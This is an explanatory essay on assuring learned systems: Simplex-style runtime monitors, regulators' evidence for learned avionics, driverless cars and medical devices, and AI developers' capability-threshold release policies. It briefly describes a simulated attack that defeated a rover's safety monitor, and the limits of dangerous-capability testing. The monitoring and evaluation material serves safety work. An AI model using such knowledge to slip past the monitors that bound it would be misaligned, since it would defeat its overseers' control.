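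In such cases, the operator can lower the total risk by keeping the release small for as long as it runs, but she learns very little from its success. She then needs other grounds for moving to full release, such as a design that limits the damage from a single failure.

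## Putting a verified limit around an unverified component

An engineer can sometimes limit the damage from a rare failure by adding a much simpler component that prevents a catastrophe whatever the learned component does. The whole system then has a hard bound, even though the learned component has none. Network admission already relied on this idea. A filter at the network's edge holds every sender to its declared rate, however the application behaves.

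Control engineers call the design runtime assurance. It suits systems too large for a neural-network verifier, since nobody has to prove anything about the network. Ancel et al. (2022) say the monitor must be independent of the component it watches, simpler than that component, and less likely to fail.

### The Simplex loop

The original version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment. It combines a high-performance controller, which today is often a neural network, with a simple fallback controller and a monitor that switches control between them.

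The loop runs many times a second. Sensors measure the system's state, such as its position and speed, and the learned controller proposes a command. The monitor works out where that command could take the system and whether the fallback could still keep it within its limits from there. If so, the command goes through. If not, the fallback takes over until the system is well away from danger, and the monitor returns control to the learned controller.

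Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, with a fallback that brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The fallback needs 25 metres to stop the car. If the monitor checks only every tenth of a second, switching at 25 metres would be too late, because the learned controller could accelerate between checks. At, say, 3 metres per second squared, the car would cover 2 metres before the next check and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 25.8 metres to stop. The monitor can therefore allow full acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 27.8 metres away, or 31.8 metres if the brakes take a further 0.2 seconds to respond.

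The engineer has to prove three things about such a design:

- **The safe set.** This is a set of states that all respect the limit and that the fallback never leaves. In the example with instant brakes, it contains every state in which the stopping distance is no longer than the distance to the obstacle. Braking shortens both by the same amount, so the car stays in the set.
- **The switching rule.** The monitor must be sound, so that it never passes a command that could take the system out of the safe set before the next check.
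- **The reaction time.** The monitor and the fallback must always finish before their deadlines, which requires a worst-case execution time for both programs.

The bound holds because the system starts in the safe set and, at each check, either the monitor passes a command that keeps it there or the fallback keeps it there. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) prove this for a version that gives the learned controller one chance to propose a better command before the fallback acts. The proof assumes nothing about how the learned controller chooses its commands.

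### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built the loop on real hardware in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. Their first system was a pendulum that a motor-driven arm must balance upright. The learned controller was a neural network with 769 parameters, and the fallback was a standard linear controller.

The pendulum's state x consists of four numbers, two angles and the speeds at which they change. The monitor combines them into an instability index, xᵀPx, where P is a fixed table of 16 numbers. The index is 0 when the pendulum is upright and at rest. Nesti and colleagues chose P so that the fallback should be able to recover from any state with an index below 1. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1, and back to the network only when the index falls below 0.1. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching.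 When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control, the fallback stabilised the pendulum, and the network then took over again.

The control loop has a period of 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 samples, the round trip to the network took up to 3.976 milliseconds, which leaves almost no margin. The monitor treats a late answer as a fault and switches to the fallback, so safety doesn't depend on the round-trip time. It does depend on the timing of the programs on the safe side. Nesti and colleagues report that each step of those programs took less than 4 microseconds, but these are observed times, not proved limits.

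The demonstration falls short of a hard bound in other ways. The proof requires the monitor to check the predicted next state, but this monitor checked only the current one. The team left out the prediction because computing time was limited and because the problem it guards against never occurred in their experiments. They tested the safe set by simulating states along its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no state from which the fallback failed, but they acknowledge that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

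The second system was a rover that drove along a corridor using a laser scanner. As the rover approached a wall or obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. The team set these zones by experiment, because the wheels slipped on the floor. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan.

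Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack that doubled the speed the network could request, from 1 to 2 metres a second. The rover still finished the course without a safety stop, and the monitor slowed it where the walls were close. But they had kept the side zones narrow to avoid needless stops in a two-metre corridor, which they justified by the network's limit of 1 metre a second. The attack raised that limit, so the design no longer guaranteed that the rover would miss the walls.

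### Fourteen tests on a fighter jet

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a runtime assurance system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The team completed 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. An AI pilot can fly the aircraft, but in these tests a human pilot gave the commands and deliberately tried to break the limits.

The fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Many times during the flight, the software simulated starting that turn immediately and computed h, the smallest margin to any limit during the turn. The aircraft is in the safe set as long as h is at least zero. This avoids computing the whole safe set in advance, which is very hard for a system with eight state variables.

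The system blends the two commands and so avoids an abrupt switch:

> command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The pilot flies the aircraft when it is far from every limit, where h is large and λ is close to 0. The fallback has full control at the edge of the safe set, where h is 0 and λ is 1. The constant β sets how sharply control passes between them. Singletary and colleagues cite a theorem that the blended command keeps the system in the safe set. The theorem requires only that the pilot's commands meet a mild continuity condition, which an ordinary neural network would also satisfy.

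The aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and on one side of a line on the map. It kept to both limits in every test, including a ten-minute test in which the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits. The acceleration the pilot feels also had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, and the aircraft exceeded this limit by fractions of a g. The software only capped the acceleration command, assuming the aircraft would follow it without overshooting, but the real controls were more complicated.

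The overshoot was harmless, but it illustrates that the safety assurance depends on the model, as Singletary and colleagues say plainly. Their model treats the aircraft as a single point and assumes there is no wind. Fourteen clean tests are too few to establish much by themselves. Even if they were a random sample of flights, they would support an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than about 19%. They are useful for checking whether the model is close enough to the real aircraft for the proof to be relevant.

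### Capping the cost of a bad prediction

The same idea works for programs that make decisions under uncertainty without controlling physical equipment. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys algorithms that use a prediction, usually from a learned model, but still have a proved limit on how badly they can perform if the prediction is wrong.

The running example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for B, and doesn't know how many days she will ski. If she knew, she would pay the smaller of B and the number of days. Without a prediction, her best fixed rule is to rent until she has paid almost B and then buy, which never costs more than twice the optimum.

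Now suppose a model predicts the length of the season. A rule from Purohit and colleagues uses a parameter λ between 0 and 1, with a smaller λ meaning more trust in the model. If the prediction is B days or more, the skier buys at the start of day λB. If it is less, she waits until day B/λ to buy. With B = 100 and λ = 0.5, she buys on day 50 in the first case and day 200 in the second.

| Prediction | Actual season | Skier pays | Optimum | Ratio |
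|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 100 days or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 days | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 200 days or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The second and fourth rows show the worst that can happen after a wrong prediction. The skier pays at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the prediction is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimum however wrong it is. For λ = 0.5 these limits are 1.5 and 3. When the error is small, the limit is lower than 3. If the model predicts 105 days and the season lasts 95, the survey's formula limits the cost to 1.71 times the optimum, and the skier actually pays 1.57 times the optimum.

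Setting λ to 0.1 improves the limit for a correct prediction to 1.1 but raises the other limit to 11. For large B, no fixed rule can improve one of these limits without worsening the other. The skier must choose λ before she knows how good the prediction is.

Using the safe rule only some of the time would not cap the cost. Suppose the skier tosses a coin, following the safe rule on tails and the model alone on heads. If the model wrongly predicts a short season, on heads she keeps renting, and after 10,000 days she has paid 10,000 when 100 would have been enough. Averaged over the coin toss, her cost is about 51 times the optimum, and it grows with every further day. The cap exists because the safe rule always buys eventually, just as the Simplex monitor always keeps the fallback available.

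An operator who can afford three times the optimal cost could admit any predictor under this rule without testing it, and would need measurements only to find out whether it saves money. But the limit covers one decision rule in isolation. Zhao and colleagues note that such guarantees usually leave out the cost of producing the prediction, and that guarantees for separate components don't automatically combine when the components share a system.

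### A complex channel beside a simple one

Simplex needs a fallback that certainly works. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby asked what an assessor can claim if it only probably does. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, restate their result. Two channels receive the same demands, for example to shut down a reactor, and the system fails only if both fail. Channel A is complex and fails on a known share of demands. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it never fails in its intended use. Then

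> P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

If both probabilities are 0.001, the chance of joint failure is at most one in a million.

B can fail only if it is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails. The system then fails whenever A fails and B is imperfect, so the bound is the probability that both are true.

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes independence. An assessor could not simply multiply two ordinary failure rates of 0.001, because separate programs tend to fail on the same demands. B's imperfection is different because B either has a design fault or does not, and this does not vary from one demand to the next. If A is known to fail on one demand in 1,000, learning that B has a fault does not change the chance that A will fail on the next demand.

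Nobody knows either number exactly, and an expert's doubts about them may be connected. Suppose there is a 1% chance that both teams worked from a misunderstood requirement. If they did, both probabilities are 0.05, and otherwise both are 0.0005. Each still averages about 0.001, but the chance that both fail averages about 25 in a million instead of one in a million.

Burns and Littlewood argue that this problem is avoidable when the only failure of interest is a missed deadline. They propose measuring A's running times and using static analysis for B, which would contain only the critical code. They consider the two estimates independent as well, because the sources of doubt are then so different. They assume the deadlines themselves are right, since a deadline too lax for safe operation would defeat both channels.

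This arrangement would suit a learned A, because testing can support a failure rate of 0.001 far more easily than one in a million. The 0.001 for B is much harder to justify. It expresses confidence in an argument about a program, and one observed failure of B would raise it to 1. The one in a million combines two cases. With a probability of 99.9%, the system never fails, and otherwise it may fail as often as A does, up to about 1,000 times in a million demands. The figure should therefore not be read as one failure in every million demands.

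### When the monitor needs learned perception

The F-16's limits involve quantities that instruments measure directly. A car's monitor, however, has to detect obstacles in the road, and the best obstacle detectors are neural networks. If the monitor and the learned controller rely on the same detector, neither will respond to a pedestrian it misses.

Perception Simplex, an earlier design by some of the *Synergistic Simplex* team, gives the monitor its own detector, a conventional algorithm that groups laser measurements by their geometry. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. More distant obstacles therefore have to be taller. The car's maximum safe speed is the highest at which it can still stop within the distance where detection is guaranteed. The guarantee assumes that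 the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

This monitor cannot detect which lane an obstacle is in, so it also brakes for some obstacles that are not in the way. Bansal and colleagues let it use the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee, which covers only faults in obstacle detection, provided the lane estimate neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor depends on it. The guarantee would not hold if the monitor used output from an earlier processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor.

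The condition is harder to meet in a working car than in a design. In Bansal and colleagues' test system, one network produces both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and laser inputs, so a bad input could plausibly spoil both. The monitor might then place an obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake. Their own formulas give a higher risk in that case than with the original monitor. They reply that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, which is true, but the original monitor would still have braked for the obstacle.

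### When there is no safe fallback

The engineer has to find a manoeuvre that is safe from every state the system will be allowed to reach. If no such manoeuvre exists, there is no safe set and no bound. A car can usually stop, but stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and the F-16's level turn works only if there is enough clear airspace to complete it.

More often, a fallback exists but its proved safe set is small, and the learned controller may operate only within that set. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge this set for a mobile robot by preparing several fallbacks and choosing among them while the robot runs. Each extra fallback needs its own proof, as does the switching between them, so the verified part becomes more complex.

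### Harms that are not conditions on the state

A monitor can enforce only limits that it can check from its measurements. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service robot in a care home. A caregiver tells the robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A monitor that reads position and speed can stop the robot from hitting a resident, but it can't check whether the caregiver had the authority to send the robot into the room, or whether a plan that leaves out the water still meets her request.

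Engineers can translate some of these rules into physical limits, such as turning a rest period into a list of rooms and hours that the robot must avoid. But the proof doesn't cover mistakes in the translation. Bensalem and colleagues want separate checks on the plan before the robot moves, and they list the automatic translation of informal instructions into checkable rules as an open problem.

Even a purely physical monitor may not check whether a vehicle can complete its journey. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), runtime filters for vehicles mainly check for collisions and road boundaries. A delivery vehicle could pass every check and still take a route that leaves it without enough charge to reach its destination.

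### When the fallback takes over too often

Needless intervention is the runtime counterpart of a false refusal. Bansal and colleagues simulated a car passing an obstacle in a neighbouring lane, ten times with each design. The unguarded car finished all ten runs. The car finished one run with the original monitor and seven with the monitor that used lane estimates. These figures exaggerate the loss because the simulation ended each run when the car stopped completely, whereas a real car could have driven on. The monitor was still worth having, because when the obstacle was in the car's own lane and the learned system missed it, the unguarded car crashed in all ten runs and the guarded cars in none.

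Repeated switching can also make the system oscillate. When the F-16's pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth. A sharper transfer of control would have reduced this, but it would have given the pilot less authority near the limit. The pendulum's two thresholds avoid the oscillation but similarly restrict the network, which stays switched off until the pendulum is almost upright.

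The proof does not limit how often the fallback takes over. That frequency depends on the learned controller and the conditions it meets, so the operator has to measure it. To show with 95% confidence that a car completes at least 99% of its trips without an intervention, the operator needs 299 trips in a row without one.

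## What aviation, road-vehicle and medical regulators accept

Regulators of aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices weigh the evidence for learned systems differently. Aviation authorities look mainly at how the developer built the system, while the case for driverless cars increasingly rests on measured crash rates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised a learned eye-screening device that missed about one in eight diseased patients in its trial.

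### One in a billion, approved on process

On a large airliner, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must occur less than once in a billion flight hours on average. European and American guidance sets looser limits for milder failures. For example, the limit for a "major" failure, one that noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, is one in 100,000 hours.

Aviation authorities ask software developers to follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011. They don't ask for a measured failure rate, because nobody can test software for billions of hours before its first flight. DO-178C gives each program a level from A to E according to the worst consequence of a failure. Level A covers catastrophic failures and level C major ones.

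The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet: 71 for level A and 62 for level C. The developer has to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, then show how thoroughly those tests cover the code. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A supplement, DO-333, lets the developer replace some of the tests with proofs.

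According to DO-178C, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for that software.

Littlewood and Strigini objected to this substitution. They paraphrased the standard's position as saying that aviation software must have a very low failure probability, that nobody can prove it does, and that it will therefore be certified by some other method that is not sufficient. Some readers called this a caricature. In their 2011 retrospective, they add that there is little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the chances of success. They also argue that following good practice can support a claim about the probability that a program has no faults, but provides little evidence for any particular failure rate above zero.

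Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor defend the process in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They argue that a clean record can mislead. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. In support of the process, they also report that in nearly 30 years, with some 27,000 commercial jets in service by 2021, investigators had not attributed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements under the standard.

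That record is impressive, but it is itself a measurement. If 27,000 jets each flew 3,000 hours a year, it would take about 37 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one per billion hours. The record also pools many different programs, so it is good evidence that the process usually works but much weaker evidence that the next program will meet the target.

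It also leaves out accidents in which the software did exactly what its requirements specified. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 partly because a requirement delayed the ground spoilers and thrust reversers until both main wheels carried weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor describe both cases and conclude that the weakness lies in the requirements. A proved bound has the same weakness, because the requirement it is proved against can be wrong.

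Other engineers argue for accepting DO-178C as it is because a failure probability of one in a billion is impossible to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between two approval methods means asking which would allow fewer accidents, and that this is a question about probabilities. They are right about that, but they don't offer a method that would have justified the one-in-a-billion figure before the first flight.

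### Where the process breaks down for a trained network

DO-178C assumes that a person wrote each part of the program for a reason that someone else can check. A trained network has no such parts. The code that runs it is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a few inputs can execute every statement, but doing so reveals almost nothing about the network's behaviour, which depends on its weights. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the problem as a low-level design that the machine develops and nobody can trace directly to functional needs.

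SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 and are writing a standard to fill the gap. The August 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and stop learning before they enter service. It excludes functions whose failure would be classed as worse than major. The first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

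SAE International and EUROCAE say the limit at level C protects against the uncertainties of a new technology. It also keeps learned components roughly within the range of failure rates that measurement can help verify. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 units running continuously could complete in just over four months. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours.

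The slides leave partly open what kind of evidence counts. They treat a deployed model like any other software, as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. A detector that misses one aircraft in a thousand isn't correct in the ordinary sense, but it can meet a requirement that permits that many misses. Checking such a requirement takes a statistical test, so a process-based standard calls for measurement when the requirements are written this way.

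### European and American rules for learned avionics

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far handled learned systems case by case. Its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, a set of extra requirements for products that existing rules don't adequately cover. EASA issued it after applicants proposed neural networks in certification projects. An applicant must show that it meets every applicable objective in EASA's guidance paper, which makes the guidance binding for that project.

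In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes a general framework of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will connect the framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

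EASA's proposal limits how critical a learned function may be at first and rules out learning during operation. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that developers must retrain offline and introduce each new model through a documented change process. They must also define the operating domain, show that the training and test data represent it, set measurable performance indicators, and watch for deviations in service.

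EASA (2026) sorts applications by the role they leave to people. Level 1 is assistance, level 2 is cooperation under human oversight, and level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human intervention. The guidance goes further than the binding rules. In June 2026 EASA put out for comment a draft that extends to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the Halldale article that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for level 2 or for the part of level 3 that people can override.

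EASA says a tool may not need qualification if people or other software fully and independently check its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A learned program that searches for proofs could therefore remain unqualified if a trusted program checks every proof it finds.

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once deployed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It proposes to begin with lower-risk uses and build on experience. The roadmap sets a direction for policy but contains no acceptance threshold. The British Military Aviation Authority (2025) is similarly cautious. It refers to conventional safety monitors that bound a system's overall behaviour, and warns that adaptive systems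 would be hard to certify.

AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported in October 2025 that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation. The closest candidate was PilotEye, a camera system that detects other aircraft. Its developer, Daedalean, was seeking level C approval from the FAA and EASA, according to AIN (2025). CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager thought a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. EASA's account of its AI work for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities names no approved product.

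### How many miles a driverless car needs

In the United States, no federal agency approves a driverless car before it goes into service. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards, most of which concern equipment such as brakes and lights, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. Some states, including California, also require permits. The implicit standard is the human driver, which provides a benchmark for measured performance that aviation software lacks.

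Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far cars would have to drive to meet that standard. They applied the formula for a clean test record, counting each mile as one test. At American drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula gives the 275 million miles that Bishop and colleagues cite. They then asked two harder questions: how many miles it takes to estimate a rate to within 20%, and how many it takes to show that cars are 20% better than people. The second calculation allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement.

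| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, covers about 22 million miles a year. It would have to drive for 12.5 years without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and for about 500 years to show that its rate is 20% lower. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and that developers and regulators would need other methods.

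The number of miles needed depends heavily on how much safer the cars are. By the same reasoning, showing that cars halve the injury rate takes about 16 million miles, a tenth of what it takes to show a 20% improvement.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven far enough to test the argument. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driverless operation, up to January 2025, with human driving. They took the human rates from crash records for the same areas, left out motorways, and adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95% interval 39% to 99%).

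The interval is wide because such crashes are rare, but even its lower end is a substantial improvement. In its public safety data, Waymo reports a 91% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles to September 2025.

Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, which also chose the human benchmark. Human drivers' cars are older on average than Waymo's, and their record includes drunk and sleeping drivers. A comparison with sober drivers in new cars would be more demanding. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re comes closer to that. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two bodily-injury claims, where ordinary drivers would have had about 26. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reduction was still about 90%. Waymo staff also took part in that study, but liability claims are harder for a company to define in its own favour.

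Both studies pool results from many software versions. As with the airliner record, good pooled results are more direct evidence for the developer's process than for its latest update. They can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Nobody had been hurt, so the fault did not show up in crash rates.

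Measurement can now settle whether Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they operate, and the evidence that they do is strong. It cannot yet settle whether they cause fewer deaths, because the cars have not driven far enough. At the national rate, 127 million miles would bring 1.4 deaths on average, so a fleet as dangerous as ordinary traffic would have a 25% chance of recording none. Showing that a fleet's death rate is no worse than the human one takes 275 million miles if there are no deaths, 435 million if there is one, and 578 million if there are two.

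It is also hard to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did nothing to cause the death, but a fair comparison has to include it because human rates include drivers who were not at fault. When the expected number of deaths is one or two, counting or excluding one such death can change the result.

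A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with at most two deaths. A large commercial service could drive that far in a few years, so Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles is too high if the cars are that much safer. But the software would have changed many times by then.

### The safety case in European and UN rules

European authorities approve vehicle types before sale, so they must decide whether to admit a system before it has any record in service. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For a few manoeuvres, such as another car cutting in, a collision counts as preventable if a model of a competent and careful driver would avoid it. Engineers can check a system against this requirement scenario by scenario,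 but only for scenarios someone has listed.

For fully automated vehicles, EU Regulation 2022/1426 gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles an hour, the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, so the EU limit is lower. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets it would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at that speed. No manufacturer can do that before approval, so the assessment has to rest on other evidence.

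The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems would require a manufacturer to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The draft uses a careful and competent human driver as its benchmark. Assessors would examine the safety case, audit the company's safety management, and run their own tests on tracks and public roads. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 for a vote by its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, planned for June.

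The assessors' tests are far too few to estimate a death rate, but they can show that a claim in the safety case is false or that a simulation doesn't match the real vehicle. Manufacturers would also have to monitor their vehicles after approval and report what they find.

### Clinical performance and planned updates

To be sold in the United States, a high-risk medical device needs evidence that gives the FDA reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness. Most devices that use machine learning take a shorter route, in which the developer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA sets no general limit on the failure rate. It also expects documentation of how the developer built and tested the software, but it judges a diagnostic device mainly by how often its answers are right and hardly relies on proofs about the network.

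IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, was the first device to give a screening decision on diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. The trial enrolled 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary-care sites and compared the device's results with expert readings of more detailed images. The device correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

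The trial's goal was to detect 85% of patients with the disease. The observed rate was higher, but the analysis included only about 200 such patients, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 82% to 92%. The trial therefore doesn't establish at that confidence level that the true rate is at least 85%.

The device misses one diseased patient in eight. That is acceptable here, though it would not be for a flight controller, because many patients with diabetes don't have regular eye examinations and the disease usually progresses slowly. A negative result comes with an instruction to return in 12 months, when a second test may catch a missed case. If the two results were independent, both tests would miss only 1.6% of diseased patients. The true figure is probably higher, because the same network examines the same eye each time.

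A medical device may need a new review when its developer retrains the AI in it. Since 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan for an AI-enabled device should describe the specific changes the developer intends to make, set out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and assess the risks of the changes. The developer can then make updates that follow the plan without a new submission, but generally needs one for changes that go beyond it, such as a new intended use.

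The FDA thereby authorizes versions that don't exist yet, on the condition that they later pass a specified test. Suppose a plan for an eye-screening device requires each version to show, with 95% confidence, that it detects at least 85% of cases, based on a test of 500 new patients who have the disease. Under the exact binomial limit, a version could miss at most 61 of them. A version with a true detection rate of 87.4%, the rate IDx-DR achieved in its trial, would fail more than half the time. A lower threshold or a larger trial would wrongly reject fewer such versions, but both have to be set before the results are in.

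The guidance and EASA's proposal both require the developer to set the rules for a change in advance, but they differ in how much the regulator then delegates. The guidance lets a plan cover updates that software implements automatically, whereas EASA's proposal forbids learning during operation.

### What moves the balance

The table compares a typical safety-critical use in each field.

| | Flight control | Driverless taxi | Eye screening |
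|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from one bad failure | Possibly hundreds of deaths | Injury or a few deaths | Delayed treatment |
| Experience available before approval | A few thousand flight hours | Millions of test miles | Hundreds of patients |
| Comparison | Earlier certified systems | Human drivers on the same streets | Experts reading the same eyes |
| Chance to intervene | Seconds, without being able to stop | Often a safe stop | Another examination within a year |

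The severity of a failure determines how low a failure rate the evidence must support, and the amount of use determines how quickly that evidence accumulates. Eye screening needs the least experience because its tolerable error rate is a few per cent or more, which can be measured with hundreds of patients. Flight control has a very low tolerable failure rate and little operating experience before approval, so the authorities rely on assessing the development process. A driverless taxi service is in between, because regulators can judge its injury rate from its driving record but still need a safety case for deaths.

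Regulators can ask whether a system is safer than what people use now, instead of whether it is safe. That question is easier to answer, provided the comparison group faces the same conditions, and the answer can justify admitting an imperfect system when the alternative is a tired driver or no eye examination at all. The comparison is weakest for a function that no person performed before, because there is no existing failure rate to compare against.

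The chance to intervene matters because it limits the harm done by a system that should not have been admitted. A missed diagnosis that a later examination corrects does less harm than a control failure at low altitude, even if the two are equally frequent. But EASA warns that merely placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. For example, a pilot with only a few seconds to notice a learned system's error may provide no protection.

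## How developers decide to release general-purpose AI models

The developer of a general-purpose AI model usually decides for itself whether to release it, using its own tests and a policy that it wrote. Eye-screening devices can be judged against a target detection rate, and driverless taxis against human drivers, but there is no such standard for the harms that worry the developer most, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Nobody can prove a worst-case bound on the model's behaviour either.

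### From threshold to decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger protection in place. Testers try to show that a new model is below the threshold. If they can't, the developer treats the threshold as reached and adds safeguards, such as refusal training, filters that block dangerous exchanges, and limits on who gets access. It then judges how much risk remains and decides whether to release the model.

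Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 included trials of how much the model helped people who were trying to acquire biological weapons, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). The tests did not show that the model was dangerous, but Anthropic could not rule out that it gave meaningful help, so it released the model under its stricter safeguards. Its policy required evidence of safety, which reduces the chance of admitting a dangerous model, but the safeguards may also block harmless requests.

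The thresholds are much less exact than the specifications a verifier needs. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a broad goal. Careful testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many".

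In February 2026, Anthropic also began to put less weight on whether a model crosses a capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes the change. Part of the reason may be that Mythos Preview scored at or near the top of many of the tests, so they could no longer be used to measure the limits of its abilities.

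### Why a failed attempt proves little

A test establishes only a lower limit on what a model can do. If testers ask a model to break into a well-protected computer and it succeeds, it has the ability, but if it fails, it might still succeed with a different prompt, better tools or more time. Ruling out a danger requires an upper limit on what anyone could get the model to do.

If testers make a hundred attempts and all fail, the binomial formula gives an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate per attempt, at 95% confidence. This limit holds only for the method the testers used, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who has a better one.

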